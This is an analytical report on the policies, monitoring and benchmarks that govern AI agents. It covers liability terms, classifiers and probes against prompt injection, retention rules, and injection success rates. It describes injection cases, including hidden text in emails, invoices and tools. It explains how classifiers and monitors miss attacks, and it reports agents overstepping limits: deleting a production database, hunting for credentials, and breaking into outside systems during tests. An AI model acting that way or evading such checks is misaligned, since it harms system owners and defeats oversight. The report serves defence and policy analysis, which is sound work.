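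Anthropic's Safeguards Team looks for violations of its usage policy. If the company suspects one, it may warn the user, slow or limit their access, or suspend or close the account. Automatic checks can also block an output, though Anthropic notes that a block does not in itself mean the user broke a rule. OpenAI can also withdraw access, and users can appeal. These measures affect the account or the model's output, but not the agent's permissions.

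### Who answers for an agent's actions?

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) cover "dots", the company's autonomous agents, and related features. Customers decide what access and authority to give these agents and are responsible for what the agents do and share. Customers must also oversee the agents in a way that suits the task, including by setting appropriate limits and reviewing the agents' actions. ConductAtlas dates these duties to 30 September 2026. OpenAI's business customers are responsible for everything that happens under their accounts, including what people do through applications the customers built.

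Individuals accept much the same responsibility under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which also warn that Claude's actions may contain errors or not work as the user intended. The terms cap Anthropic's liability at $100 or the user's last six months of payments, whichever is greater. Someone who pays $20 a month could therefore recover at most $120, even if the agent caused greater losses.

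The version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* for US government customers generally limits each side's liability to twelve months of fees and rules out compensation for lost data. Anthropic may defend a customer against third-party claims, but only those over intellectual property. ConductAtlas reports that customers must cover claims against Anthropic that arise from their inputs or from breaches of its policy. It also quotes a clause that makes Google's business users cover certain liabilities, and notes that EU consumer law may limit how far such clauses apply to individuals.

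Customers choose an agent's permissions, so it makes sense to hold them responsible for those, but it makes less sense to hold them responsible for the judgement of a model they did not train. Making customers pay for an accident prevents it only if they would otherwise have been careless, and PocketOS already had a strong reason to protect its own database.

### A customer attacks someone else

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes the security of agents that people deploy for honest purposes from criminals' use of agents to attack others. Usage policies work best against criminal use.

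A customer who tells a coding agent to break into a competitor's servers violates both Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules. The provider has a fair chance of finding out, because the customer's instructions and the agent's tool calls usually pass through its servers. It can then close the account, which takes the model away from the person responsible. Anthropic also forbids banned users from returning through another account.

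A provider may struggle to recognise violations of its usage policy. Anthropic allows security testing with the system owner's permission, but an authorised tester may give an agent the same commands as an attacker. The commands don't show whether the owner gave permission, so Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program through which testers can apply for adjusted safeguards.

How much Anthropic can see also depends on where the customer buys the model. Under its *Service Specific Terms*, Anthropic has no access to inputs or outputs on Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, two cloud services that host Claude, unless it has designated the model a "Covered Model". It may keep and review the inputs and outputs of Covered Models, even for customers whose contracts otherwise say it will not retain their data.

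An attacker may also be using someone else's account. Suspending it would stop the attack, but the account's owner would lose access too.

### An outsider plants text

Suppose a stranger emails hidden instructions to the owner of an assistant, and the assistant forwards the latest sales figures to an outside address. Anthropic's policy prohibits using prompt injection to get around the safeguards in its products, but it applies to people who submit inputs to those products. The stranger only sent an email, and may never have opened an account or agreed to any terms.

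The owner did agree to the terms, but they fit the situation badly. Anthropic's commercial terms define inputs as whatever the customer or its users submit to the service. The assistant's harness submits the stranger's email together with the owner's request, so on a literal reading the planted instructions are the customer's input. Anthropic would have little reason to punish a customer for this, but the contract, like the model's input, fails to separate the owner's words from the stranger's.

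The email and the forwarding call both reach the provider's servers, so the provider might notice a crude attack. It would have much more trouble telling whether the owner wanted the figures sent. If it closed the owner's account, the owner would lose the assistant and the stranger could email somebody else. The provider could sanction the stranger only if the stranger also had an account and the provider could connect it to the attack.

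The people who hid text in court filings faced consequences from judges, not from AI providers. The Brazilian lawyers and the Connecticut plaintiff were representatives or parties in their cases, so the courts knew who they were and had power over them. An attacker who sends a malicious email can easily stay anonymous and out of a court's reach.

Providers have more power over people who write tools. In its Software Directory Policy, Anthropic sets rules for the MCP servers, skills and other software that it lists for Claude users:

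- Tools and skills may not contain hidden instructions.
- Their descriptions must match what they do.
- They may not interfere with Claude's use of other tools.
- They may not direct Claude to fetch instructions on how to behave from outside sources.

AIR's web-design skill would have broken the rule on outside instructions, and Invariant Labs' poisoned adding tool would have broken several others. People who submit software to the directories promise Anthropic that it complies, and Anthropic can stop listing it if it doesn't. OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* similarly bind people who develop apps for its services, including apps that connect through an MCP server. But neither contract binds someone who publishes a malicious server elsewhere for people to install.

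### A deployer grants too much access

Suppose a company gives an email assistant a token that opens every employee's mailbox, although the assistant needs access to only one. Anthropic's policy has no rule about how much access an email assistant may hold. According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic tells users to make sure they have the authority to grant Claude access to another service, but the clause does not require that the task need that access. The company has the authority because it owns the mailboxes.

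OpenAI's requirement to set appropriate limits comes closer to addressing these failures. A token that gives an agent access to every mailbox would arguably break it. But OpenAI does not define "appropriate", and the requirement is in a section about its own agent features, so it may not cover a harness that a customer builds on the API.

The provider usually cannot see what a token gives access to, so it is unlikely to sanction anyone before something goes wrong. A sanction afterwards would fall on the company that holds the account. The administrator who created the token might never hear about the sanction, and the employees whose mail leaked have no contract with the provider through which to complain.

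Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts warns more directly against this kind of access, but it is not legally binding.

### An agent deletes the wrong files

No one clearly broke a usage policy in the PocketOS case. The agent deleted a volume, but software cannot be a party to a contract. Jer Crane had not asked for the deletion. Even if OpenAI's ban on destroying property had applied, it covers only property that belongs to someone else, and PocketOS lost its own data.

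PocketOS also used Claude through Cursor, so Anthropic's paying customer was presumably Cursor rather than the company that suffered the loss. Anthropic's policy still covers end users in PocketOS's position, but it lists what they may not do and does not guarantee that the agent will behave well.

A provider that receives an agent's traffic can see a deletion request, since its own model wrote it. But the request may not show whether the volume holds test data or a company's bookings, and even the PocketOS agent apparently misjudged this.

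Closing an account would not recover any data or make the model more careful. The provider is best placed to improve the model, but the contract limits its liability and therefore gives it little financial reason to do so. Providers have other reasons to care, since Crane's post reached millions of people and customers can move to a competitor.

### Why refusing forbidden requests does not close the gap

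Providers also train their models to refuse requests that their policies forbid. This helps when a customer asks for malware, because the request itself is a reason to refuse. But the policies permit forwarding files, running database queries and paying invoices, and companies deploy agents to do these things. Such an action becomes wrong when the agent takes it without an order from someone authorized to give one.

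Suppose an agent handles a company's invoices. In one case, its owner tells it to pay invoice 381. In another, the owner asks only for a summary of the invoice, but the invoice contains hidden text telling the agent to pay it. The agent makes the same tool call in both cases, with the same amount and recipient. A rule that considers only the content of the call must therefore allow both payments or block both. The correct response is to allow the payment the owner requested and block the one prompted by the hidden text.

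In a hypothetical case where the agent makes 10,000 such payments and planted text caused five of them, a rule based on content alone can only allow them all or block them all. Real attacks often leave more clues that a check can use, such as an unfamiliar bank account. But an attacker who knows about the check can try to make the request look routine.

A model has more information than the tool call contains, because its input includes the owner's request and the invoice. To use that information, it has to keep track of who wrote each part, which the models that Ye and colleagues examined often failed to do. Training on the instruction hierarchy addresses this problem directly, whereas refusal training teaches a model only which requests are harmful.

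Accidents raise a similar difficulty. Deleting a volume is normal maintenance if it contains only test data that the user wants removed. An agent that refused all deletions would have saved PocketOS's database, but it would also have been unable to clean up a test system.

### What the policies do achieve

Usage policies give providers a clear basis for removing known attackers, and Anthropic reserves the right to act on suspicion. The policies probably also deter some customers, though it is hard to know how many, because an attack that someone decided against leaves no record. ConductAtlas quotes a clause under which Anthropic may suspend a business customer because one of that customer's users broke the rules. A company that has built its product on one provider's model has a lot to lose from a suspension, so it has a good reason to watch what its users do.

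Policies can also require deployers to add safeguards. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review a model's recommendation before the deployer uses it to decide whether a job applicant advances. This rule would cover the NCSC's example, in which a recruiter's model approves a CV because of a hidden line. A reviewer who read the CV properly might see that the candidate was unsuitable, even without finding the line.

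An attacker could exploit an exception in Anthropic's human-review rule. The rule exempts some decisions that wholly favour the individual, so an insurer can pay a claim in full without human review. The exemption is reasonable if the aim is to protect people from unfair refusals, but it also means that a person does not have to check the decision when hidden instructions in a claim lead the model to approve it in full.

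Anthropic's strictest requirements apply to machines that could injure people. For example, if a model controls an industrial lift without human approval of each action, a qualified person must be able to stop the lift at any time. The lift or a separate controller must also enforce any limits on speed or force regardless of the model's output, so these limits would still work if planted text took complete control of the model. Anthropic also tells users to consider prompt injection when they assess such systems.

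No equivalent requirement applies to an agent that can delete every customer record. Anthropic could add one. Its commercial terms already oblige customers to answer reasonable questions about how they use the service, so it could ask what an agent's token permits, but it would have to rely on the deployer's answer. PocketOS, for example, would have answered that its token was only for managing domains.

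## What does a provider's monitoring catch, and what does it miss?

A customer may describe an agent's permissions wrongly, but the provider can also look at what the agent does. Activity monitoring usually finds misuse after the model has responded, whereas an in-line check can act before the harness carries out a tool call. If an email assistant is about to forward sales figures to a stranger, an in-line check could block the email, while activity monitoring might find it a week later, along with twenty similar ones from other customers.

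### Looking for patterns across requests

Many harmful projects look innocent when each request is viewed separately. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave an example quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in another about remote access or what security tools can detect. Together, the questions might point to a planned cyberattack.

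Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives similar reasons for comparing requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. Attackers can also spread espionage and extortion campaigns over many requests. Anthropic stores prompts and outputs for a time so that automatic classifiers can look for these patterns across requests. Its staff cannot read the stored conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can open one if, for instance, a classifier flags it. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access.

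In all these examples the customer means harm, but in an indirect injection the customer is the victim, and the account may look completely normal until the agent reads the planted text. If an attacker puts the same text on a public web page or sends it to thousands of inboxes, however, the provider could notice it in many customers' tool results, while each deployer would see only what its own agent read.

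### Anthropic's probes and auto mode

Anthropic uses two in-line checks against injection. Probes inspect tool results before the model acts on them. In auto mode, which lets an agent work without asking its user to approve each step, a classifier can also block risky tool calls. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how both checks work in Claude Code.

The probe runs on Anthropic's servers and scans whatever a tool returns, such as a file, a web page or the output of a command. If the text looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the probe adds a warning to treat it with suspicion and keep to what the user asked for. The model still receives the text and may follow it, so the probe makes an injection less likely to succeed but doesn't rule it out.

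The classifier is another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic described the system. It skips searches and file reads because they cannot change anything, and edits inside the project because the user can review and reverse them. It examines most other actions, including operating-system commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. When auto mode starts, the harness cancels some of the user's broad standing approvals, which would otherwise let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier.

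The classifier first gives a quick yes or no on each action, and is instructed to block if in doubt. If it decides to block, it reasons through the same material before making a final decision. More than twenty default rules cover actions such as deleting cloud storage in bulk, sending internal data outside, searching for usable credentials and turning off logs. A blocked agent receives the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, the harness stops the agent and prompts the user for a decision. If no user is present, it ends the process.

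The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out tool results so that planted text cannot reach the classifier directly, and leaves out the agent's own commentary so that it cannot sway the classifier towards approving an action. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to an outside address "for validation". The classifier does not receive the file, but it can still detect that the user did not ask the agent to send passwords anywhere.

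The classifier also guards against accidents, and Anthropic tuned it mainly for those. In one case from the company's internal incident log, an agent hit an authentication error and began searching files and settings for other tokens. The PocketOS deletion started in a similar way. Auto mode is designed to block this kind of search, but PocketOS was using Claude through Cursor, which has its own harness.

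Anthropic tested the classifier on real and synthetic tool calls:

| Test | Error | After the quick answer | After the second look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Blocked a harmless action | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Allowed the action | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Allowed the action | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second look prevents most needless interruptions, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) has not clearly authorised the agent to overwrite the project's history.

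Whether the classifier is good enough depends on how well people would review the commands themselves. Claude Code users approve 93% of the prompts they receive, often without much thought. In an Anthropic study of 1,053 paid testers, people caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%, according to Hyrax's *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug 14* (2026). Anthropic cited the study when it made auto mode the default on several plans. But paid testers may be less careful than an engineer responsible for a live database, and Anthropic says auto mode should not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

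### What developers get through the API

The probes run in many Anthropic products, and always in Claude Cowork, according to Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. Auto mode is available in Claude Code and in all products that use Anthropic's Chrome connectors. These checks reduced the share of attacks that succeeded in most of Anthropic's tests.

Anthropic presents both checks as features of its products, so they may not run for developers who build an agent on the bare API. Those developers do get the model's trained resistance to injection. Anthropic also applies real-time safety classifiers to traffic, but it describes these as part of enforcing its usage policy. Such a classifier would not obviously stop an agent from forwarding a file, so the developer has to add any check on whether the owner wanted it sent.

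OpenAI offers API developers a form of monitoring aimed more directly at agents. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that looks for agents misinterpreting their instructions while they handle sensitive data or make destructive changes. It reviews the model's reasoning and actions as the job proceeds, but it does not hold up each action until the review is finished. Coverage depends on which of OpenAI's interfaces the developer uses:

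| Interface | Does this system monitor it? | Can it stop the conversation? |
|---|---|---|
| Responses API, with a feature that preserves context between requests | Yes | Yes |
| Responses API, without such a feature | Yes | No, but it can alert the developer |
| Chat Completions API | No | No |

Two agents with the same model and tools could therefore get different protection if their developers used different interfaces. Other safety checks still apply to Chat Completions.

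Even when OpenAI can stop a conversation, the developer's harness must still cancel any actions it has queued when it receives the error. OpenAI warns developers not to retry the blocked job automatically, as software often does after a network fault. The alert contains only an identification number, which the developer uses to look up the details. The reason for the alert may be blank, including for customers whose data OpenAI does not retain.

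### What the traffic leaves out

A provider can read a tool call but may not know whether the deployer's rules allow it, and it knows little about what happens afterwards. An email tool's output may show that a message was delivered, but not who opened it or what they did with the attachment. OpenAI tells developers to check their own records to confirm that an agent stopped, because a successful block on OpenAI's side does not prove that it did.

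A hijacked action can also look exactly like the job the user requested. Zhang and colleagues tested an agent on a disputed refund. If auto mode's classifier were checking this agent, it would receive the user's instruction to follow the order record and a tool call to pay the buyer's higher figure. It would not receive the record, which arrived as a tool result, so it could not detect that the amount was wrong.

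Anthropic accepts this limitation to keep planted text away from the classifier. It also tried including tool results and the agent's messages, but the classifier then did worse on overeager actions. Anthropic thinks this is partly because a longer record is harder to read and gives the agent's own account more influence.

Accidents can be just as hard to recognise. In the September case, Claude Code's script followed folder links into a live project. A classifier could have read the script before it ran, but clearing a test copy would probably have looked reasonable, and finding the links would have required inspecting the developer's disk.

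### Illustration: why most alerts can be false

Successful injections are probably rare compared with ordinary use, so even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that one session in 100,000 contains an injection. A monitor detects 95% of these sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary ones. These figures are invented, but they show what would happen in ten million sessions:

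| | Injected | Ordinary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |
| Alerts | 95 | About 10,000 | About 10,095 |

The share of alerts that are real is:

95 / 10,095 ≈ 0.9%

At five minutes per alert, a reviewer would need about 840 hours to find the 95 real cases, and the monitor would still have missed five others. If the provider closed an account after every alert, about 99 in 100 closures would follow false alarms, and most of the rest would punish the victim of an attack.

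Even if a monitor caught all 100 injections, it would still be the case that only about 1% of its alerts were correct. Cutting false alarms by 90% would raise that share to about 9%.

A second check can help much more if it makes different mistakes. Suppose it has the same accuracy as the first and its errors are independent. The two checks would both flag about 90 injected sessions and ten ordinary ones, so 90% of the sessions they both flag would be real injections. In practice, the errors are unlikely to be independent. Planted text that reads like a normal invoice might get past both checks, and a harmless email full of commands might trigger both.

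False alarms do less damage when software can handle them easily. In Anthropic's test, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. At that rate, a job with 200 such actions would average nearly one false block, but the agent can usually recover by trying another approach, without anyone having to investigate.

### How long providers keep the evidence

Activity monitoring requires past traffic to search, but some customers pay for the provider to store very little. Under zero data retention, a provider generally does not keep prompts and outputs after returning a response. Companies have good reasons to want this, because an agent's input can include anything it has read, and in NordLayer's case that included production passwords.

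In-line checks can still work when the provider stores no data, because they run while it is processing the request. Patterns across interactions are harder to find. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* says that the company's existing safety systems for customers with zero data retention evaluate each interaction individually.

The main terms are set out in Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, Anthropic's *Covered Models*, Anthropic's *API and data retention* and OpenAI's developer documentation. As of November 2026, they were:

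| Arrangement | What the provider keeps |
|---|---|
| Anthropic API, standard | Inputs and outputs for up to 30 days; up to two years if flagged as a policy violation, with classifier scores kept for up to seven |
| Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models | Inputs and outputs for at least 30 days by default, on every platform that offers the models |
| Anthropic API, zero retention | No inputs or outputs after the response, except where needed to comply with law or combat misuse |
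| OpenAI API, standard | Abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days in most cases |
| OpenAI API, zero retention | No customer content in those logs, apart from rare exceptions for images and files |

Zero retention has exceptions. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, and it may keep a flagged conversation for up to two years. OpenAI can deny a particular customer zero retention on a model if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, but it must notify the customer in writing. Some features are also excluded because they cannot work without storing data.

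Anthropic began requiring 30-day data retention for its most capable models in June 2026. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, the company predicted that the requirement would be unpopular and could hurt its business, but said retention was essential for detecting sophisticated attacks spread over several requests. The same month, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which automatically looks for such attacks and sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the underlying conversation.

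Anthropic later announced a similar compromise. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that stores the monitoring data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls, with a phased rollout from autumn 2026. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications. This exception currently covers some of the models for which Anthropic considers retention most important.

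These systems could keep much of the benefit of monitoring without giving the provider a large store of confidential data. But an investigator who sees only a narrow signal has less evidence than one who can read the conversation, so the customer may have to help work out what happened.

Some agents send the provider no traffic. A company can download an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek V3.1 or GLM-5, and run it on its own computers. The model's developer then has nothing to monitor and no account to suspend. The company may prefer this for privacy, but it has to run any checks itself.

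### An alert does not stop an agent

OpenAI's 2026 incidents, which happened during its own testing and training, show how long detection and response can take. They are not examples of prompt injection, because planted text did not cause them.

In July, OpenAI agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report dates the main activity to about 11–13 July. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to check whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems. The investigation did not find evidence that OpenAI's agents might have been behind the intrusion until 20 July.

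Another case took much longer to come to light. An OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for health statistics on 18 June. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, and emailed the responsible agency on 10 September. OpenAI thus took 54 days to notice the access and another 30 to tell the agency, a total of 84 days.

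The email went to a public mailbox that staff checked once a day, as Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports. The agency passed the report to the Australian Signals Directorate five days later. The government's systems had also missed the access, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

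On 20 September, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes of an agent's unauthorised access to an outside service, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents*. OpenAI later found similar cases, some of which its monitoring had not flagged at the expected severity, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*.

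OpenAI controlled the model, the harness and the test environment in these cases, so it had far more information than it would have about a customer's agent. The comparison is imperfect, though, because some of the agents in the July incident ran with reduced safeguards that do not reflect OpenAI's commercial service. OpenAI also strengthened its monitoring in August, and the September alert came far more quickly than the July discovery.

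Even a 15-minute delay would have been too long to prevent many ordinary accidents. The PocketOS agent deleted the production database in nine seconds, and the September file deletion took 103 seconds. Only a check that ran before the command could have prevented either loss. An alert could still have helped the owners learn what happened and stop the agent from doing anything else.

### The case for monitoring

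Monitoring is more useful when an attack continues or spreads. If the same planted text appears in many customers' sessions, the provider can update its probes for all customers, including those whose agents have not read it yet. If the attacker has an account, the provider can close it. A deployer who sees one strange email has much less evidence than the provider does that it belongs to a campaign.

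Providers can also use stored records to find incidents that nobody noticed at the time. OpenAI discovered the Australian access during a later review of its models' activity. It has since notified dozens of outside organisations about agents that bypassed security controls or otherwise affected their systems, according to Mediafax. Although these warnings came late, they still let organisations change any exposed passwords and look for further damage.

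Anthropic has searched its own tests in a similar way. Tom's Hardware reports that the company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude had internet access and found three in which the model had broken into real companies' systems. Finding three cases among so many would be hard without keeping the records and searching them automatically.

Monitoring results can also improve the models and checks. OpenAI turned failures it had observed in real use into new tests, and found that models that did better on those tests also behaved more safely in production. For example, it noticed that models became worse at remembering instructions during long jobs, and training them to remember helped them stay within their instructions for longer. OpenAI also built a monitor that reviews the whole course of a job and can pause the session when an agent seems to be bypassing a restriction.

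Anthropic's 52 overeager actions also came from real sessions. In each case, an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The company now uses such cases to test and adjust auto mode. Its monitoring of internal use also caught an early version of Claude Opus 5 guessing passwords after the model had accidentally been logged out of a service.

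## How often do injections succeed against current models?

Injection success rates in published tests of a single model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, range from 0% to 91%. The rate depends on the attacks, the number of attempts and which safeguards are switched on, so it means little without those details.

The newest comparison across providers is *FrontierBreach*, in which the security company PromptArmor ranks 22 models, including Google's Gemini 4 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. PromptArmor takes professional tasks from an existing benchmark and adds attacks modelled on real ones its researchers have found. The attacker may want to steal data, install ransomware or tamper with a system.

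| Model | Attack success rate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Muse Wonder (Meta) | 15.2% | ±5.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

PromptArmor marks these results "k=5", the usual notation for five attempts. The margins of error are wide, so the order near the top is uncertain. GPT-6 Astra could easily be as good as Gemini 4 Argon or as weak as Fable 5.2. But the difference between the top and the bottom is too large to be chance. A deployer who chose Grok 4.5 over Gemini 4 Argon would take on a much bigger risk with the same tools and permissions.

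PromptArmor advertises its benchmark as the one with the highest success rates against leading models, so it had a reason to look for attacks that work. That makes the benchmark a usefully hard test, but its success rates therefore do not describe the average malicious email. PromptArmor ran every model at medium reasoning effort, so results may differ at other settings. It tested GPT-6 Astra but not its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

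OpenAI's own results show that its recent models resist direct injections better than indirect ones. In October 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, so about one in 10,000 direct attacks and one in 35 indirect ones succeeded (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed only about 0.05% of direct attacks from GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, but did worse when attacks came through tools and outside content. A buyer who sees only the direct figure will overestimate how safe an email assistant is, because an attack in a stranger's email is indirect.

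According to Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the card. The cards for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 describe those tests in the most detail.

### Attempts and scenarios

In July 2026, Anthropic published results for Opus 5 from a coding test with 40 scenarios. An automated attacker made 200 attempts at each scenario. It succeeded in 0.56% of attempts, or about 45 of 8,000, but it succeeded at least once in 13 scenarios, almost a third of the total.

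The first figure is closer to the risk from a single planted comment in a code repository, while the second is closer to the risk from someone who can plant comments repeatedly without being noticed. With Anthropic's probes scanning the tool results, the attacker succeeded in 0.18% of attempts and in four scenarios.

VentureBeat reported both single-attempt and repeated-attempt results for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, in a test where the model operated a computer through the screen. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the breach rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. News reports often give only the lower, single-attempt rate, but quoting the share of scenarios breached without mentioning the 200 attempts can make a model look worse than it is.

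### The Gray Swan benchmark

Most benchmarks use a fixed set of attacks, which makes it easy to compare models. The security company Gray Swan built one of the most demanding benchmarks with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and several model developers. The benchmark's attacks came from public competitions to hijack leading models, like the one that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe. Gray Swan removed duplicates and kept attacks that worked well against several models.

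The scenarios cover coding, ordinary tool use and operating a computer through the screen. An attack succeeds if the agent does something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making a payment the user did not intend.

The July version had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. With 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 5.5% against Opus 4.8, the predecessor of Opus 5. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more often than 15 attempts against Opus 5.

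By September, Gray Swan had added scenarios and attacks from newer competitions, for a total of 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Anthropic reports that on this version, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 4.8% against Opus 5. Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate, at 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

The rate for Opus 5 had more than doubled in two months, probably because people had found better attacks, although Gray Swan had also changed the set-up by testing the newer Claude models with Anthropic's misuse classifiers switched on. A deployer who chose Opus 5 in July because of the 2.0% would have relied on a figure based on the attacks known at the time.

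The comparison with other companies' models is imperfect. Gray Swan tested those models through their public interfaces, which may include extra safeguards. It tested Claude models without any protection designed against injections, so the difference probably does not favor Anthropic. A model attacked in a competition also tends to do badly on the benchmark built from that competition, because people tailored their attacks to it. Anthropic therefore leaves such models out of its September results.

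Anthropic's models come first on the benchmark it chose to publish. On PromptArmor's test, Fable 5.2 ranks behind both Gemini 4 models and GPT-6 Astra. The two results are consistent because Anthropic's comparison did not include those three models, but which model is "most robust" depends on the attacks and models tested.

### Why 15 attempts are not 15 times as dangerous

Suppose each attempt has the same chance p of success and no attempt affects any other. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

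1 − (1 − p)^k

For Opus 5 in July, p was 0.2%, or 0.002. Fifteen independent attempts would then succeed this often:

1 − (1 − 0.002)^15 ≈ 3.0%

Gray Swan measured 2.0%. Rounding explains some of the difference, since the true rate for one attempt could be as low as 0.15%, but even that rate would give 2.2%.

The rest is probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, so repeated attempts mostly succeed where an attack has already worked. If 20% of attempts succeeded in one of 100 scenarios and none succeeded in the other 99, the average would still be 0.2% per attempt. Fifteen attempts at each scenario would breach the weak one about 96% of the time and the others never, so the overall rate would be only about 1.0%.

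The effect is much larger over many attempts. Gray Swan's results for Claude Opus 4.5, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, show how far the formula can go wrong:

| Attempts | If attempts were independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

Persistence may not help an attacker much against an agent whose job is hard to attack. Agents with weaker jobs are more exposed, and a deployer cannot tell from an average success rate which kind they have.

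Clustering also matters when an attacker has many targets. If 500 assistants run the same model on similar tasks, they will respond similarly to the same malicious email. With an average success rate of 0.2%, most emails might then hijack none of the assistants while an unusually good one hijacks hundreds, rather than each email hijacking about one. An attacker can test emails on their own copy of the assistant and send only one that works.

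### Attackers who learn

Tests with a fixed set of attacks cannot show how a defence performs against someone who studies it and works around it. In *The attacker moves second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues took 12 published defences against jailbreaks and injections and tailored attacks to each, using automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. The developers of most of those defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

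Anthropic cites this paper as a reason to use attackers that improve with practice. Anthropic's coding test uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan. Shade learns which attacks work by practising on the 40 test scenarios against earlier Claude models. Gray Swan then runs it unchanged on the newer models.

Shade has an advantage over most criminals because its attacks were developed on the exact tasks used in the test. Real attackers rarely know what a company's agent will be doing, and making 200 attempts could attract attention. But Shade's attacks were not developed on the model being tested, whereas a criminal can buy access to the newest model and practise on it.

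For the September card, Gray Swan also ran a stronger version of Shade that had trained for longer on a wider range of attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, with the number of scenarios breached out of 40 in brackets. All the models used extended thinking, which means they reasoned at length before acting.

| Model | Older attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
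|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% (31) | 86.87% (40) | 34.09% (39) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |

The share of attempts that Opus 5 resisted fell from more than 97% to about 9% when the attacker improved and the scenarios stayed the same. Even with the probes, the stronger attacker eventually breached every scenario.

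Anthropic calls this a stress test under a highly permissive threat model, and I agree that 91% is not an estimate of what customers will experience. Still, the result shows that the older attacker's figures were low partly because that attacker was limited. Readers of the July card probably could not have known this, since Anthropic had described the older test as permissive too.

To its credit, Anthropic published the stronger test and plans to use it as its main coding benchmark from now on.

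### When a safeguard weakens the defence

Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 5 against the older attacker, even though it did better on the Gray Swan benchmark. Anthropic traced almost all of the gap to one of its own safeguards.

A classifier checks requests to Fable 5.1 for signs of hacking. If it finds any, the system passes the request to Opus 4.8, an older model. This fallback is meant to keep customers from using the more capable model for cyberattacks. But text planted in a coding job can also trigger the classifier, and then the older model handles the request containing the injection.

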